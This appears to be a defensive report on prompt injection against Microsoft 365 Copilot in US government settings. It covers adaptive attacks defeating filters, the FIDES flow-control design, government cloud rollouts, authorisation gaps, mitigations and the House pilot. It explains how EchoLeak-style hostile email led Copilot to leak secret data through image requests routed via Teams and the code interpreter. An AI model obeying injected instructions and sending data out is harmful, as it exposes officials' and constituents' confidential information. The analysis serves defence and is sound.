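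Another problem with the 1% is that developers usually measure a miss rate on a fixed collection of known attacks, while real attackers can write new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the inventors had reported that almost no attack succeeded. For each defence, the team chose an attack method that it could adapt. Software proposed an attack, scored the result, changed the text and tried again. More than 500 people also wrote attacks in an online contest.

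The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test, but over 95% of the adapted ones. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, including Model Armor, the Google tool that screens prompts and responses in Gemini Enterprise, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not fix the problem. Many of the texts that got through looked harmless, as Aim's email had.

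The team gave its attackers plenty of computing power and let the software attacking a filter see the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. An outsider who emails a ministry sees no such score, but can buy the same assistant, practise on a private mailbox, and send the ministry only what works there. Many contestants in *LLMail-Inject* got through without seeing a score.

The generous conditions may explain why Nasr and colleagues broke combined filters while nobody solved the hardest challenges in the contest's second phase. The contest's full set of defences also included a judge and a check on the model's activations, which the *Attacker Moves Second* team did not test. Combining good filters can therefore make an attack harder but cannot rule it out. A test of such a defence can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", in the team's words.

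Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extended the argument in 2026 by describing how an attacker can make a forbidden transfer of information look proper by misrepresenting it, changing the apparent rules of the setting, or mixing it with legitimate transfers. Stricter rules would block some genuine requests, as in their travel refund example, and FIDES is explicitly designed with this tradeoff.

### Trust and secrecy labels

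*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which applies an idea that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Software outside the model attaches two labels to every piece of data. The trust (integrity) label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and the secrecy (confidentiality) label records whether an outsider may read it. Because ordinary software keeps the labels, nothing in an email's text can change them.

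When the model reads several pieces of data together, anything it writes might depend on any of them. The result therefore takes the lowest trust and the highest secrecy among its sources. Write *t* = 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, and *s* = 1 for secret and 0 for public. The rule for combining two pieces of data is

(*t*₁, *s*₁) ⊔ (*t*₂, *s*₂) = (min(*t*₁, *t*₂), max(*s*₁, *s*₂)).

Combining a trusted, secret progress report with an untrusted, public email gives (1, 1) ⊔ (0, 0) = (0, 1), which means the mixture is untrusted and secret. Adding more text can never make it more trusted or less secret.

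A more detailed version replaces "secret" with a list of people who may read the data, and only people on every list may read data combined from several sources. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex's assistant reading an email from Priya that contains sales figures and another from Marco, who may not see the figures yet. A reply that draws on both emails may be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant may not send it to Marco on its own. Nobody in this example is an attacker, so the rule also prevents honest mistakes.

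FIDES checks the labels each time the model asks to use a tool, and it can apply two rules. The trust rule allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted text influenced the request. The secrecy rule allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is permitted to read the data.

### An EchoLeak-style email under these rules

Suppose an official asks about project X and the assistant's search returns both an internal progress report and a hostile email. The context's label changes at each step.

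| Step | Label of the new material | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| The official asks the question | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The search adds the progress report | Trusted, secret | Trusted, secret |
| The search adds the hostile email | Untrusted, public | **Untrusted, secret** |
| The model obeys the email and writes an image address containing text from the report | Untrusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |
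| The app prepares to request the image from an outside server | | **Request refused** |

The request breaks both rules, because untrusted text influenced it and it would send secret text to a server that an outsider can read. The data stays inside even though the email has completely fooled the model.

The refusal in the last row depends on how developers set up FIDES. The basic design by Costa and colleagues checks only tool calls and treats an answer to the user as harmless. EchoLeak's image was part of the answer, so basic FIDES would have let the data out. Costa and colleagues note that developers can move the check so that it covers answers too.

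Microsoft's later article suggests treating links to sites outside an approved list as public channels. This rule would have missed EchoLeak's route through Teams, which was on Copilot's approved list. To block that route, the rule would have to treat as public any service that fetches outside addresses on request, even if Microsoft runs it.

A strict system would soon become useless if every outside email lowered the trust of the entire conversation. FIDES limits this by storing untrusted text under a name and giving the main model only the name. When a task requires reading the text, FIDES passes it to an isolated model with no tools, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. If the official asks the assistant to schedule any meeting requested in recent mail, the isolated model can output "yes" or "no" for whether there is a request, then extract the date and guests in a fixed format.

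A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so an attacker has very little room to give instructions. The attacker can still make the answer wrong, or make the isolated model return an empty or false summary. FIDES is better at stopping data theft than at stopping a contractor's email from misleading an official about a deadline.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack, each paired with attempts to hijack the agent. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 hijacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Hiding tools that the task did not need reduced this to 20, and FIDES with its rules switched on reduced it to zero.

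AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, and the figure of zero comes from the team reclassifying them after reading them, as it did for the other systems. Some of the reclassified attacks across all the systems had changed the text of an answer without triggering a forbidden action, which could still harm an office. More importantly, the team marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. The test therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not how often an organisation would label its data correctly.

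The protection was expensive. The next table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | No protection | Rules without hidden text | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's abstract and introduction present the result more favourably. The introduction states that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but this is true only if the basic agent enforces the same rules. FIDES's completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection, which is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between a protected and an unprotected assistant.

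Office tasks had the smallest loss, at 16 points. Only 5% of them required the agent to decide its next step from what it had read, compared with 44% of the banking tasks. Many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule is meant to prevent. Even a better model could not complete those tasks without breaking the rule.

Other failures came from the model rather than the rules, such as when GPT-4o confused the names of hidden texts. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, completed 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Current models are much stronger than either, so the loss from model errors has probably shrunk.

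Attacks also reduce the usefulness of an unprotected agent. When the researchers added hostile text to the office tasks, FIDES completed 64.0% of them and the unprotected agent completed 62.8%. An organisation that receives many hostile emails might therefore lose little usefulness by adopting such rules for office work, though this did not hold for the other three groups of tasks.

### Where flow rules can fail

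Attackers try different wordings to get past a filter, but against FIDES they would look for a wrong label, an unguarded output channel or a user who approves everything.

Labels are harder to assign in an office than in a benchmark. Software can label an email by its sender's domain, but a colleague may forward a stranger's message, a contractor may edit a shared document, or an attacker may take over an employee's account. In each case the text can look internal although an outsider wrote it. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. They also say a system could raise a document's trust after an injection classifier has cleared it. This would let the assistant complete some tasks that the defense otherwise blocks, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy.

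Forgotten labels are another danger. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announces a version of FIDES for developers, explains that a data source without a label counts as trusted and public. If someone connects a new mailbox and forgets to label it, that mailbox loses the protection and they get no warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

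The rules also have to cover every exit route. A check on images alone would have missed two of the three ReLeak attacks that Simonovich reported. Costa and colleagues' proof covers secret data that flows directly into a public channel, but not signals such as timing and the size of network messages. Even if no forbidden text is sent, an outsider who can watch which actions an agent takes, and in what order, may still learn something, much as ZombieAgent's attacker learned from ChatGPT's choice of addresses. The trust rule reduces this risk by keeping untrusted text from triggering consequential actions.

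Refusals can frustrate users. Once the agent has read untrusted text directly, everything it does for the rest of that run counts as untrusted, unless a developer removes the text. The developer version can ask the user for approval instead of refusing. This restores the human decision that EchoLeak had removed, but Microsoft warns that constant approval requests make people less vigilant. Someone who answers a dozen legitimate requests a day will probably approve a hostile one too. Microsoft also concedes that these prompts give users only part of the reason for a refusal.

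### Whether Copilot has such a rule

Microsoft appears not to have announced FIDES, or any equivalent, for Microsoft 365 Copilot. In July 2025, it listed FIDES under research that would inform future defences. In May 2026, it released a version for developers as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding assistant, also called Copilot, has another experimental version, which users must switch on and which covers only some tools.

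Microsoft 365 Copilot has parts of the idea. According to Microsoft's documentation, it applies an organisation's sensitivity labels to its answers, and these serve as secrecy labels. The rule that lets administrators exclude outside email, which is still in preview, is a crude form of trust label.

A check on the combination seems to be missing. The preview rule withholds a contractor's email from Copilot altogether. Under flow control, Copilot could use the email and the internal report together, and the software would block only a request that would send the report outside.

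## Copilot in the US government clouds

Many American public bodies run Microsoft 365 in a government cloud, a separate environment that Microsoft reserves for them and their contractors. The three government clouds, from least to most restricted, are GCC (Government Community Cloud), GCC High and DoD. Microsoft released Copilot in all three between December 2024 and December 2025. Their extra protections mainly concern where Microsoft keeps data and which of its staff can access it, and EchoLeak depended on neither.

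### Who uses each cloud

Federal, state, local and tribal governments can use GCC, as can contractors that handle data for the US government, according to Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview*. GCC High serves federal agencies and defence contractors whose data comes under stricter rules. Only the Department of Defense may use the DoD cloud. None of the three is for classified information, which is kept in separate clouds that are cut off from the internet.

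GCC is the least restricted of the three clouds. In *Microsoft 365 G7 Is Here. Mostly. Sort Of*, Miller (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, describes it as the tier for state governments or smaller organisations. Senior federal officials have used it too. ProPublica reports that in 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC and stole email from the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

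Microsoft makes stronger commitments about staff access and data storage in the stricter clouds, GCC High and DoD. Its staff have no standing access to customers' content in either cloud, according to Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC High and DoD*. An employee who asks for temporary access must be a US citizen and pass checks including employment, criminal record and fingerprints. For the DoD cloud, Microsoft must also keep the data physically separate from that of customers outside the federal government, and meet ten requirements beyond the highest civilian level.

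Microsoft's customer support for GCC High and DoD is outside the accredited service, so Microsoft warns customers to check that a support agent is allowed to see sensitive information before sharing it. Microsoft does not offer Copilot in government clouds outside the United States, so public bodies in other countries cannot buy the same arrangement.

### When Copilot arrived, and with what

The table gives the dates for Microsoft 365 Copilot and some later features. It draws on four posts by Microsoft employees: Narloch (2024), *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC generally available starting December 13th*; Carlson (2025), *New AI capabilities available for Government environments*; Jones (2025), *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High*; and Jones (2026), *Continuing our momentum*.

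| | GCC | GCC High | DoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot available | 13 December 2024 | 1 December 2025 | August 2025 |
| Web search at launch | Off, with no switch for administrators | Off unless administrators enabled it | Off unless administrators enabled it |
| Code interpreter | By April 2026 | By April 2026 | By April 2026 |
| Agent Builder, for making simple agents | August 2025 | By April 2026 | Not listed in April 2026 |
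| Connectors to other companies' data sources | By April 2026 | By April 2026 | Not listed in April 2026 |

Oddly, the DoD cloud, the most restricted, got Copilot before GCC High, the middle one. Narloch had given summer 2025 as the target for both. The DoD cloud met it, but GCC High slipped to December. The announcements can also be confusing. Carlson lists SharePoint agents among the DoD cloud's features, then notes below the list that agents are not available there.

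GCC was the only government cloud with Copilot while EchoLeak worked. Copilot arrived there on 13 December 2024 and Microsoft finished fixing the flaw sometime in May 2025, so GCC customers could have been exposed for 139 to 169 days, if the flaw existed in their version. The other two clouds avoided the flaw because they received Copilot after the fix. As far as anyone outside Microsoft can tell, this was luck, since nobody has described a government security check that found EchoLeak.

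The late start did not help with ReLeak, because all three clouds had the code interpreter by April 2026, months before Cato reported a way to extract data through it.

Agents soon followed. By July 2026 customers in GCC High and DoD could use agents that act in other software through its programming interfaces, according to Microsoft's *Declarative agents with Actions available in GCC High and DoD* (2026). In August Microsoft began rolling out support in all three clouds for agents that have interactive displays and use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools (Microsoft, *Support for MCP Agents with Interactive UI Widgets in Government Clouds*, 2026). Miller reports that G7, Microsoft's new AI-centred suite for government, went on sale on 1 October in GCC only.

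An agency that approved Copilot at launch approved a product that mostly summarised and drafted text, but eighteen months later the same name covered software that runs code and triggers actions in other systems.

### The 2025 pricing agreement

On 2 September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced an agreement with Microsoft under its OneGov programme. Customers with G5, an upper-tier government subscription, could get Copilot free for up to 12 months. GSA estimated potential first-year savings of $3.1 billion, but that figure covers discounts on many products, including cloud computing and security tools, and not just Copilot.

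Agencies could opt in to Microsoft's OneGov deal until the end of September 2026, with discounts on some products for up to 36 months, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft offers major discounts to government customers in latest ‘OneGov’ deal* (2025). The reseller Carahsoft lists GCC, GCC High and DoD as eligible for the bundle of G5 and Copilot, and excludes the Secret and Top Secret clouds (*Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement*).

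Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) describes the free offer as open to "millions of existing Microsoft G5 users". This is the number of people eligible, and neither Microsoft nor GSA said how many were using Copilot. Administrators in GCC High and DoD have had a report of enabled and active users only since August 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), and no government-wide total seems to be public.

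Agencies often ask about a product's risk when they have to justify its cost, and a free year postpones both steps until it ends. An agency whose free year began in September 2025 would have had to decide in the autumn of 2026 whether to pay, weeks before Cato published ReLeak.

### What an authorisation examines

Most buyers take an authorisation to mean that officials have found a cloud service secure enough for government data. The main civilian scheme is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), housed at the General Services Administration. A vendor hires an accredited firm to assess its service against NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP reviews the documents, and agencies can then use them to issue their own authority to operate, as Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC* explains. This is meant to save each agency from repeating the same review.

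The controls include encryption, logins, access rights, audit logs and separation between customers. In the stricter clouds, reviewers also ask where the data is and who administers it. These questions matter a great deal when the threat is a dishonest engineer or a hacker who has broken into a data centre.

ProPublica investigated GCC High using internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors. It found that reviewers could not answer even the traditional security questions about the system. The application reached FedRAMP in April 2020. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypts and decrypts data as it moves between services, starting with email. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023.

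A new director restarted FedRAMP's review of GCC High in 2024 with a new team. The team reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because several agencies already depended on it. In a cover report, FedRAMP warned of unknown risks and told agencies to take their questions to Microsoft.

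Microsoft disputes much of this. It says it supplied comprehensive documentation and never received the team's harsh feedback. Its liaison with FedRAMP, John Bergin, said there was no standard for the diagrams, so any drawing would have had something missing. Kratos, the firm that assessed GCC High, stands by its recommendation. But the two sides agree that the argument over the diagrams went on for years, and it concerned encryption, which is far better understood than prompt injection.

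One problem the 2024 team identified was how quickly Microsoft repairs vulnerabilities. This directly affects Copilot customers, who can only wait for Microsoft to fix flaws on its servers.

GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. By that account, an agency that treats authorisation as a verdict on security has misread it, though ProPublica notes that many agencies lack the staff to do their own thorough reviews. FedRAMP itself has only about two dozen employees left.

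GCC High was authorised eleven months before Copilot arrived there. In 2025 Microsoft described the release as "pending government authorization", so officials presumably made some further decision. Jones does not say what they examined. She lists "safeguards against prompt injection and misuse" among Copilot's protections in GCC High, but does not name them or give any test results. Microsoft's list of services covered in the DoD cloud omits Copilot, but it still includes Skype for Business and may be out of date. A buyer should ask for a current list and for any assessment that specifically covers Copilot.

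An authorisation is also supposed to settle who staffs a cloud service. The Justice Department bars foreign citizens from helping to maintain its systems, but in 2025 it learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers based in China had been servicing its Microsoft cloud. Microsoft used the same arrangement in GCC High. The company acknowledges that its written security plan for the department did not mention foreign engineers, but says it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

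### Would EchoLeak have worked there?

EchoLeak needed a way in, access to something worth stealing, and an exit route.

Government mailboxes accept outside email because agencies have to hear from citizens, companies and other governments. GCC High users can share documents only with other organisations in GCC High, which makes it harder for an outsider to plant a hostile shared document, but they still receive email from strangers as users elsewhere do.

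Copilot searches with the user's permissions in the government clouds too. Narloch writes that in GCC it draws on the SharePoint, OneDrive, Outlook and Teams data that the user can access. The location of the data makes no difference at this step, and neither do background checks on Microsoft engineers, since no engineer takes part in the attack. Encryption protects data as it moves between servers, but Copilot has to read the unencrypted text to answer a question about it.

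Only the data's exit route might have been different in the government clouds. The precaution Microsoft mentions most often is that web search is off by default, so that sensitive information does not leave the government cloud in a search query. This default is sensible, but EchoLeak sent data out through an image request and Teams, so turning off web search would have left that path open unless the government version of Copilot also had a better link filter or a stricter list of permitted image addresses.

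Aim's published list of addresses from which Copilot's page could load images includes two in Microsoft's clouds for classified US data, one for Secret information and one for the intelligence agencies. It also includes an address in Microsoft's Chinese cloud. The list does not show that EchoLeak threatened the classified clouds. An entry for a classified server does not mean that Copilot runs there or that anybody outside can reach it, and a browser on the open internet cannot connect to a network that is cut off from it.

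The most likely explanation is that Microsoft used one list of addresses across several clouds. If GCC had the same list in early 2025, it would also have had the entry that allowed the Teams detour. This is a guess that only Microsoft can confirm.

No public statement by Microsoft, Aim or Cato appears to settle whether EchoLeak or ReLeak worked in any government cloud. Microsoft said EchoLeak affected no customers, which would include public bodies, but that statement is about actual thefts, not whether the attack was possible. Since the government versions offer the same features under the same name, an agency would be safer to assume those versions had the same flaws until Microsoft says otherwise, and it can ask Microsoft in writing.

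### The attack and the federal controls

Each step of EchoLeak falls under controls that federal systems already have to meet. Reddy and Gujral matched them up using NIST's catalogue:

| Step in the attack | Controls |
|---|---|
| The hostile email arrives | Input validation (SI-10), spam protection (SI-8), monitoring (SI-4) |
| Copilot retrieves it for a work question | Least privilege (AC-6) |
| Copilot writes an outside link or image | Information flow enforcement (AC-4), boundary protection (SC-7), monitoring (SI-4) |
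| Teams passes the request to the attacker | The same three, plus limits on connection points (SC-7(3)) |
| Copilot omits the email from its sources | Content, generation and review of audit records (AU-3, AU-12, AU-6) |

The paper does not examine any agency's compliance, but its table helps show how a system could satisfy an auditor on each row and still leak data.

Boundary protection means monitoring and controlling traffic at a system's outer edge. Copilot's list of permitted image addresses was such a control. An auditor who checked that browsers obeyed the list would have found nothing wrong, because the outside connection came from Teams, which the list permitted.

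Least privilege is harder to apply. Under the catalogue, users and the software acting for them should have no more access than they need, and Copilot had the access it was supposed to have. An email is neither a user nor a program, so a conventional audit has no place to record what rights the sender should have.

Information flow enforcement, which requires a system to control where information may travel, comes closest to what was missing. One strict way to meet this requirement is the rule that FIDES applies, that untrusted text may not cause secret text to be sent outside. An agency can also meet it much more loosely, with a firewall and a few mail rules.

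Microsoft's guide for federal agencies includes its own, shorter matching of Copilot's settings to the catalogue. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, it lists sensitivity labels, login rules, audit logs and mail filtering. That section omits information flow enforcement and least privilege, though both appear under Copilot Studio, Microsoft's separate tool for building agents. The formal authorisation file may well cover both, but an agency that used this advisory guide as a checklist for Copilot would skip the two controls most relevant to EchoLeak.

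The guide relies on Exchange Online Protection, which filters mail, and Information Barriers, which keep groups of staff from communicating with each other, for boundary and data flow control. Neither inspects image URLs in Copilot's answers.

NIST published the fifth revision of its control catalogue in 2020, before office assistants of this kind existed. In August 2025 it proposed sets of controls adapted for AI systems, including assistants built on language models.

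### A leak with no attacker

In early 2026 Copilot processed confidential emails that its customers had told it to leave alone, and nobody had attacked it.

Organisations can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email and set a data loss prevention rule that keeps labelled items out of Copilot. On 21 January customers reported that Copilot's chat was summarising such emails anyway. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders seem to have been unaffected. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages often quote the mail they answer, so confidential text from incoming messages was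 probably exposed as well.

Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that the fault may have affected confidential emails from before 20 February and that Microsoft played the matter down. Microsoft's view has some merit. Copilot answers with the signed-in user's permissions, so the person who saw the summary could normally have opened the email. Nothing in the reports suggests that data reached an outsider.

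But an organisation sets such a rule because it does not want an AI system to process the text at all, regardless of who reads the answer. For several weeks the rule was on but did not work for two folders that hold much of what an official writes. Press reports named NHS England among the affected organisations. TechInformed found that the public copies of Microsoft's incident notices omitted when the defect began, how many organisations it affected and how many emails Copilot had processed. It is also unknown whether the defect reached the US government clouds.

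The fault matters because labels limit what a hijacked Copilot can collect. If an agency had relied on its labels to contain an attack, they would not have protected its drafts and sent mail during those weeks. Rubrik discovered ChatMate, which gave an attacker live control of a victim's Copilot, in February 2026, so the two weaknesses may have existed at the same time. There is no evidence that anyone combined them.

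### What an agency can change

Microsoft's roadmap for the government clouds does not yet include the rule that keeps outside email away from Copilot, which is the setting that would do most against EchoLeak and ReLeak, so an agency there needs a cruder method. It can withhold Copilot licences from staff whose mailboxes combine many messages from strangers with sensitive files, or turn off Work IQ so that Copilot does not use their mail and documents. Either option stops unread email from reaching the model together with internal material. Both options have a serious drawback, because caseworkers and press officers, who get the most outside mail, probably have the most to gain from summaries of it.

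Agencies in all three government clouds can use the rule that stops Copilot from processing labelled emails, which limits what an attacker can take. The rule depends on staff labelling material correctly and on Microsoft's code applying it everywhere, which the code failed to do in January. The rule also makes Copilot useless for labelled material, which may be most of what a security or legal office handles.

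Trimming permissions also limits what an attack can reach. Many organisations have SharePoint sites that far more people can open than need to, and Copilot makes these old mistakes easy to exploit because nobody has to know where a file is. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering" and recalls how freely it ranged across SharePoint. If an agency cuts an official's access from forty sites to five, an attack through that official's Copilot can reach only those five, though the official's mailbox remains fully exposed. Somebody also has to review the sites, and some staff will lose access they turn out to need.

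Turning off a feature removes one way for data to leave. Web search is the easiest to keep off because it is off by default, but Jones says that turning it on improves Copilot's answers, so there will be pressure to do it. Administrators should check the setting rather than assume it is off. When Copilot Chat, the version included with ordinary subscriptions, came to GCC, Microsoft left web search on wherever an administrator had already enabled the policy, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat now rolling out to Government Community Cloud*.

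Code execution and agents deserve more caution than web search. Rubrik and Cato both used the code interpreter to get data out, and an agent that can call outside software can also send it text. Carlson writes that administrators in GCC have to enable agents before staff can build them. An agency could leave agents off by default and allow a few for tasks that involve no outside mail. It would lose much of the automation Microsoft is now selling, and would still be vulnerable to a simple image attack like EchoLeak.

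Reddy and Gujral suggest asking the user to approve any outside request. This would have stopped EchoLeak if the request had named the attacker's server, but the user would probably have let Copilot load a picture from Teams.

Logs do not prevent an attack, but they are the only way for an agency to find out about one afterwards. Reddy and Gujral advise keeping records of prompts, sources and outgoing requests. An agency could usefully search these for a single outside email that Copilot retrieved for many unrelated questions, which is the trace that retrieval spraying leaves. The records have to come from the search software, not from the sources Copilot cites. They will also contain confidential questions and passages, so the agency has to protect them as carefully as the mailboxes. It would also need Microsoft's logs to see requests that leave from Microsoft's own servers.

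Jones writes that Microsoft considers government compliance needs before each release, which reduces the need for administrators to disable features or add controls. That may be true for data location and staff access, but it is poor advice for prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral recommend treating every new feature or data source as a new target for attack and testing it before and after release. An agency could keep a few test mailboxes with harmless planted emails and rerun the same attempts whenever Microsoft adds a feature, to check whether an old attack has started working again.

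## The House of Representatives: from ban to 6,000 licences

The House of Representatives decides for itself which software its staff may use. Its Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), who runs the House's technology and purchasing under the oversight of the Committee on House Administration, makes most of these decisions. The CAO blocked Copilot in March 2024, and 18 months later the Speaker announced up to 6,000 licences for it. The published reasons for both decisions concern which cloud services may hold House data, and do not include the possibility that Copilot could follow instructions in an email.

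### The limits of 2023

In June 2023 the House allowed limited use of the paid version of ChatGPT and banned the free one, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023) was the first in a series that ran until December 2024. According to the last report, the House gave ChatGPT licences to 200 staff for "research and evaluation", and in exchange they told the CAO how they used it. The CAO collected more than 200 uses.

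The committee also found that suppliers were adding AI to software that staff already had, so it was reaching the House without anyone deciding to adopt it. The committee therefore made purchasing approvals its main check. But in September 2023 the House was looking for a way to fast-track new AI functions from existing suppliers.

In February 2024 the CAO stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus, so offices that wanted it had to buy it themselves. They no longer had to report on their use, which the CAO hoped would encourage more of it. Without those reports, the CAO knew less about how staff were using it.

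### The ban of March 2024

On 29 March 2024 the CAO, Catherine Szpindor, told offices that Copilot was "unauthorized for House use" and that her office would remove it from all House Windows devices and block it. According to guidance obtained by Axios, the House's Office of Cybersecurity considered Copilot a risk because of "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) confirmed the email the same day.

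The House was concerned that whatever staff typed into the chatbot would go to vendor servers it had not approved. Axios notes that many companies had blocked consumer chatbots for the same reason, and that some were buying business versions whose vendors promised not to train models on customers' data.

The ban covered only the House, not all of Congress as Axios' headline said, and the CAO's office told Axios that it applied only to "the commercial version" of Copilot. It is not entirely clear what that meant, because Microsoft was already offering several products under the Copilot name, from a free chatbot to the paid assistant that works inside Outlook and Word. An application on Windows devices sounds like the chatbot, though "commercial" could cover both. ChatGPT Plus remained authorised throughout.

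On 3 April, five days after the ban, Szpindor told staff that her office would review a version for government users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024). Microsoft hoped to offer its government tools that summer, but Copilot did not reach the first government cloud, GCC, until December.

### From tests to a pilot

The CAO began testing "Office365 CoPilot" in Microsoft's commercial cloud between July and September 2024, without waiting for the government version, according to the Committee on House Administration. This was presumably Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant. In the same quarter the committee approved the House's first AI policy, HITPOL 8, which defines permitted and prohibited uses and sets up a process for requesting new ones. The House reviews the policy at least once a year.

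The early tests may have exposed the House to EchoLeak even though Copilot was banned for everyone else. If the CAO's testers still had Copilot connected to working mailboxes in early 2025, before Microsoft fixed the flaw, an outsider could have attacked them. The committee does not say how long the tests lasted or what data the testers used.

Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* dates the start of testing by technical staff to June 2025, so there may have been two rounds of testing. On 17 September, at the Congressional Hackathon, an annual event about technology in Congress, Speaker Mike Johnson announced a one-year pilot. Early adopters and leadership staff were to join the tests that month, with testing to run until November. Several AI companies were then offering their products to the government for $1, and Johnson's office said it was discussing that price with Microsoft.

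The announcement covered two products: the Copilot chatbot for House members and staff, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can connect to a user's email and OneDrive files, for a limited number of people in each office. Johnson blurred the two in his speech, promising 6,000 staff "Microsoft Copilot chat", according to FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall*. However, the Committee on House Administration's *Update on Closed Recommendations and New Initiatives* describes the 6,000 licences as being for the Copilot built into Outlook, Teams, Word and Excel, which is Microsoft 365 Copilot. The difference matters because an unread email can reach that product through the user's mailbox, but cannot reach a chatbot without mailbox access.

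### Which cloud the House uses

The House has not said publicly which of Microsoft's cloud environments its Copilot runs in. The committee's update calls it a "House-authorized cloud service", which means only that the House approved it under its own rules.

According to Microsoft's release dates, Copilot was available in the commercial cloud and GCC in June 2025, but not yet in GCC High or the DoD cloud. Unless Microsoft made an unannounced arrangement, the tests that summer ran in one of the first two. Szpindor's plan to evaluate a government version makes GCC more likely, but the 2024 tests show that her office was also willing to try the commercial cloud.

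If the House uses GCC, it may not yet be able to turn on Microsoft's rule that keeps outside email away from Copilot.

### The conditions for using it

The Committee on House Administration says committees must write an AI usage plan before they can receive licences. Any House office that wants Copilot must "in theory" have a policy, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, an August 2026 Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer. Offices could sign up from January 2026. Microsoft began training staff in February, according to *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Wilson, 2026). Aubrey Wilson works for POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, and was asking a House subcommittee to fund more support for staff.

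Copilot in the House also declines to criticise parties or politicians. This limits what it will write for staff, but it would have made no difference to EchoLeak, in which the attacker wanted office data.

The rules about data seem to conflict. The committee's update says staff may use Copilot with sensitive House data because the House has authorised the service, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that House guidance forbids putting sensitive material, such as information about constituents, into a chatbot. Both may be right if the prohibition covers other chatbots but not Copilot. One Republican aide who uses AI heavily told the Post that he didn't know all the rules.

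A rule about what staff may put into a chatbot does not fit an assistant that searches for its own material. If a caseworker asks Copilot which cases are still waiting for a reply, its search may add a dozen emails to the context, with constituents' names, tax problems and immigration histories, even though the caseworker typed none of them. House offices have a lot of this material, since constituents submitted more than 135,000 digital privacy release forms to them in the first half of 2026.

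Sensitivity labels could keep some of it out of Copilot, but the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report January — June 2026* (2026) describes them as still moving towards testing and evaluation. By then, hundreds or thousands of staff already had Copilot, and a rule that excludes labelled emails does little when few emails have labels.

### What came of the pilot

By August 2026 staff were using roughly half of the 6,000 licences, and House officials had extended the deal, according to the Post's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The report does not give the price or length of the extension. The House does not appear to have published an evaluation of how much time Copilot saved, how often it made mistakes, or whether anyone tried to attack it.

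The CAO's semiannual report says that "a successful pilot" led to the release of a secure AI chatbot to all House staff in June 2026. It does not name the chatbot or say how the CAO measured success. The chatbot might be Copilot or one of the rivals that the House was evaluating in 2025, which included enterprise versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

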